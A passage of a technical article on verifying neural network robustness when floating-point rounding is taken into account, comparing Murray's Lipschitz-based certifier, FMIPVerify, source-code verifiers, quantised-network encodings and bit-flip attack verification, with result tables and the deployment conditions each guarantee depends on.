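where L is the Lipschitz bound for the two labels. E₁ is needed because the lead computed at the original input x may be too large. E₂ covers the nearby inputs, where the program may compute a lead that is too small.

In the earlier example with the small network, the lead was 0.5 and L was 2, so the exact certifier accepted any ε below 0.25. If E₁ and E₂ are each 0.01, the condition becomes 0.5 − 2ε − 0.02 > 0, and the certifier accepts only ε below 0.24.

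A larger Lipschitz constant L can't replace the error terms. A Lipschitz bound requires the change in the output to shrink towards 0 as two inputs get closer. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz bound.

### What the allowance costs

Murray's certifier rejected every known false certificate that the exact certifier had issued, including the 598 on the three classifiers with huge added biases. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the error limits for those classifiers are large, and Murray's certifier accepts nothing for them at the usual perturbation sizes.

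On normally trained 32-bit networks, the share of test inputs certified as robust was:

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
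| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the input vectors are long relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the lead that robustness requires grows with ε. The input is about 207 times as long as ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on EMNIST. As a result, the average rounding allowance on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the average value of Lε. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

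The last column uses measurements taken before deployment. Murray runs the network on x in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the two results, plus a tiny allowance for error in the 64-bit run, bounds the actual error at x much more tightly than the worst case does. The 64-bit run also gives the size of the values in each layer, which tightens the bound for nearby inputs. Murray uses the measurement at x only to estimate the exact lead there, so the guarantee for other inputs still holds regardless of the order in which the program adds their terms.

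The calculation took between 2 and 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or up to 16 with measurements. Murray also computes the operator norms in 64-bit arithmetic with a limit on the rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10 instead of the many hours that exact fractions had needed. A sound bound therefore takes very little computation for these networks, which weakens the argument that practical soundness requires too much, although a complete verifier that accounts for rounding might still be far slower.

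Accounting for a 32-bit network reduced GPUPoly's results much more than those of Murray's certifier. Murray kept GPUPoly's analysis in 64-bit arithmetic but increased the allowance on each product to match 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly's share of CIFAR-10 images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, while the share for Murray's certifier with measurements fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The test was also easier for GPUPoly, because the modified version doesn't fully allow for 32-bit additions and has to cover a smaller set of inputs. GPUPoly carries the allowance on each product back through the layers, whereas Murray's certifier subtracts one total from the lead.

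Murray wrote the proof in the theorem prover Rocq with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions and theorem statements by hand. The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has proved correct. It supports only fully connected ReLU networks. The tests included networks with up to twelve hidden layers, and the certifier certified nothing at 16-bit precision.

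### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

Lipschitz bounds can't settle every query, but mixed-integer programming can. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines it with an allowance for rounding. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the rounded network with one that computes with intervals of real numbers wide enough to include the rounding errors. It then encodes this interval network exactly and looks for a counterexample.

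In the small network, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic could raise the computed value of a₁ + a₂ from 1 to at most about 1.0000002. A method of this kind can therefore prove a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.0000005, but not a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.0000001. The program satisfies both properties, since multiplying by 1 and adding 0 cause no rounding. The verifier may report a violation of the second property that the program can't produce, so it is complete for the interval network but not for the program.

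The solver's own rounding could also produce a false proof, even if the encoding accounts for all the network's rounding. Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.000001 is larger than the gap of 0.0000003 in this example. To rule out such errors, users would need an exact solver or a certificate for each infeasible case.

FMIPVerify's developers report that it verifies floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than complete methods such as MIPVerify. But they tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Murray describes their networks as about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz tests, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

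### Verifying the program's source code

A more direct method is to translate the network into C and give the code to a general-purpose program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. The code fixes the order of the additions, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for other orders. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested this method on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

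Precise modelling is very slow. ESBMC, one of the better tools, answered 162 problems correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. Precise modelling also did not guarantee correct answers, since another tool, PeSCo, wrongly reported ten programs as safe.

The test results also depended on the mathematical library. The code for functions such as the exponential is usually in a library, not in the translated network. When the researchers supplied code from MUSL, a standard C library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. Presumably these tools had treated a function without code as able to return almost any value. A proof that uses MUSL's exponential function applies to a program with that version of the function, and another library may round the result differently.

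### Networks that use only whole numbers

Quantised networks avoid much of this difficulty. They store weights and neuron values as short whole numbers, often 8 bits long, with a fixed scale. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Rounding happens only at specified points, usually when the program scales a result back to the short format.

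Suppose every stored number counts sixteenths. A weight of 0.3 becomes 5 and an input of 0.7 becomes 11. Their product is 55, in units of 1/256. To return to sixteenths, the program divides by 16 and rounds down to 3, which represents 0.1875 instead of 0.21. A mixed-integer program can describe this step exactly with a whole number q and the condition

16q ≤ 55 ≤ 16q + 15,

which only q = 3 satisfies. The rounding is now part of the network's definition, so the verifier needs no error allowance.

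In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas use an encoding based on this bit-precise behaviour for processors that support only integer arithmetic. It solved significantly more queries than SMT methods on most benchmarks, and was about ten times as fast on queries both could solve. Solver tolerances should be less dangerous here because different integers are at least 1 apart, though large coefficients could still cause problems.

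The order of additions matters again if the processor uses saturation, which replaces any result above the maximum with the maximum. With a maximum of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. The verifier therefore has to model the additions, including saturation, in the order the processor performs them, or prove that saturation never happens. Shortening the weights also changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the quantised network doesn't apply to the original, or vice versa.

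An exact model of the arithmetic still assumes that the stored weights stay the same. In 8-bit form, flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a property still holds after such changes. The tool first computes bounds on the outputs that the attacks could cause. If these bounds are too loose to prove the property, it encodes the question as an equivalent mixed-integer program.

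### What must stay fixed after the proof

Each guarantee depends on certain features of the deployed program:

| Method | Number format | Order of additions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT's sound mode | Not modelled | Not modelled | The proof is about the exact network |
| GPUPoly | Same as in the analysis | Any, according to its developers | Standard multiplication and addition |
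| FMIPVerify | Covered by the intervals | Covered by the intervals | A solver that gives correct answers |
| Murray's certifier | 32-bit in the main tests | Any | Rounding to nearest, no special handling of tiny numbers |
| Verifying C code | As in the code | As in the code | Same mathematical library, and a compiler that doesn't reorder operations |
| Quantised encoding | Same whole-number format | Any, unless saturation occurs | Same scales and rounding rule |

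Murray's guarantee holds for any order of addition because the dot-product bound does, although the Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition. The bound also assumes that the program multiplies each weight by its input and adds the results. The Winograd method for convolutions, one of the five that Jia and Rinard tested, combines inputs before multiplying, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Murray leaves hardware-specific routines and low-precision accelerators for future work.

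Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces 32-bit results smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ with 0 and offers no supported way to prevent this. The error is tiny, but the theorem doesn't allow for it, so Murray ran the tests with a different library. An extension of the theory covers programs that do this, but it exists only on paper, not yet in Rocq.

The competition's fixed version of ONNX Runtime has a similar limit. Ladner and colleagues say it makes borderline results reproducible, but the results still depend on the implementation. The processor could also differ between teams, because each team chose its own machine. A company that relies on a proof tied to one environment would have to record the processor, library versions, compiler settings and batch size, and repeat the verification when any of them changes.
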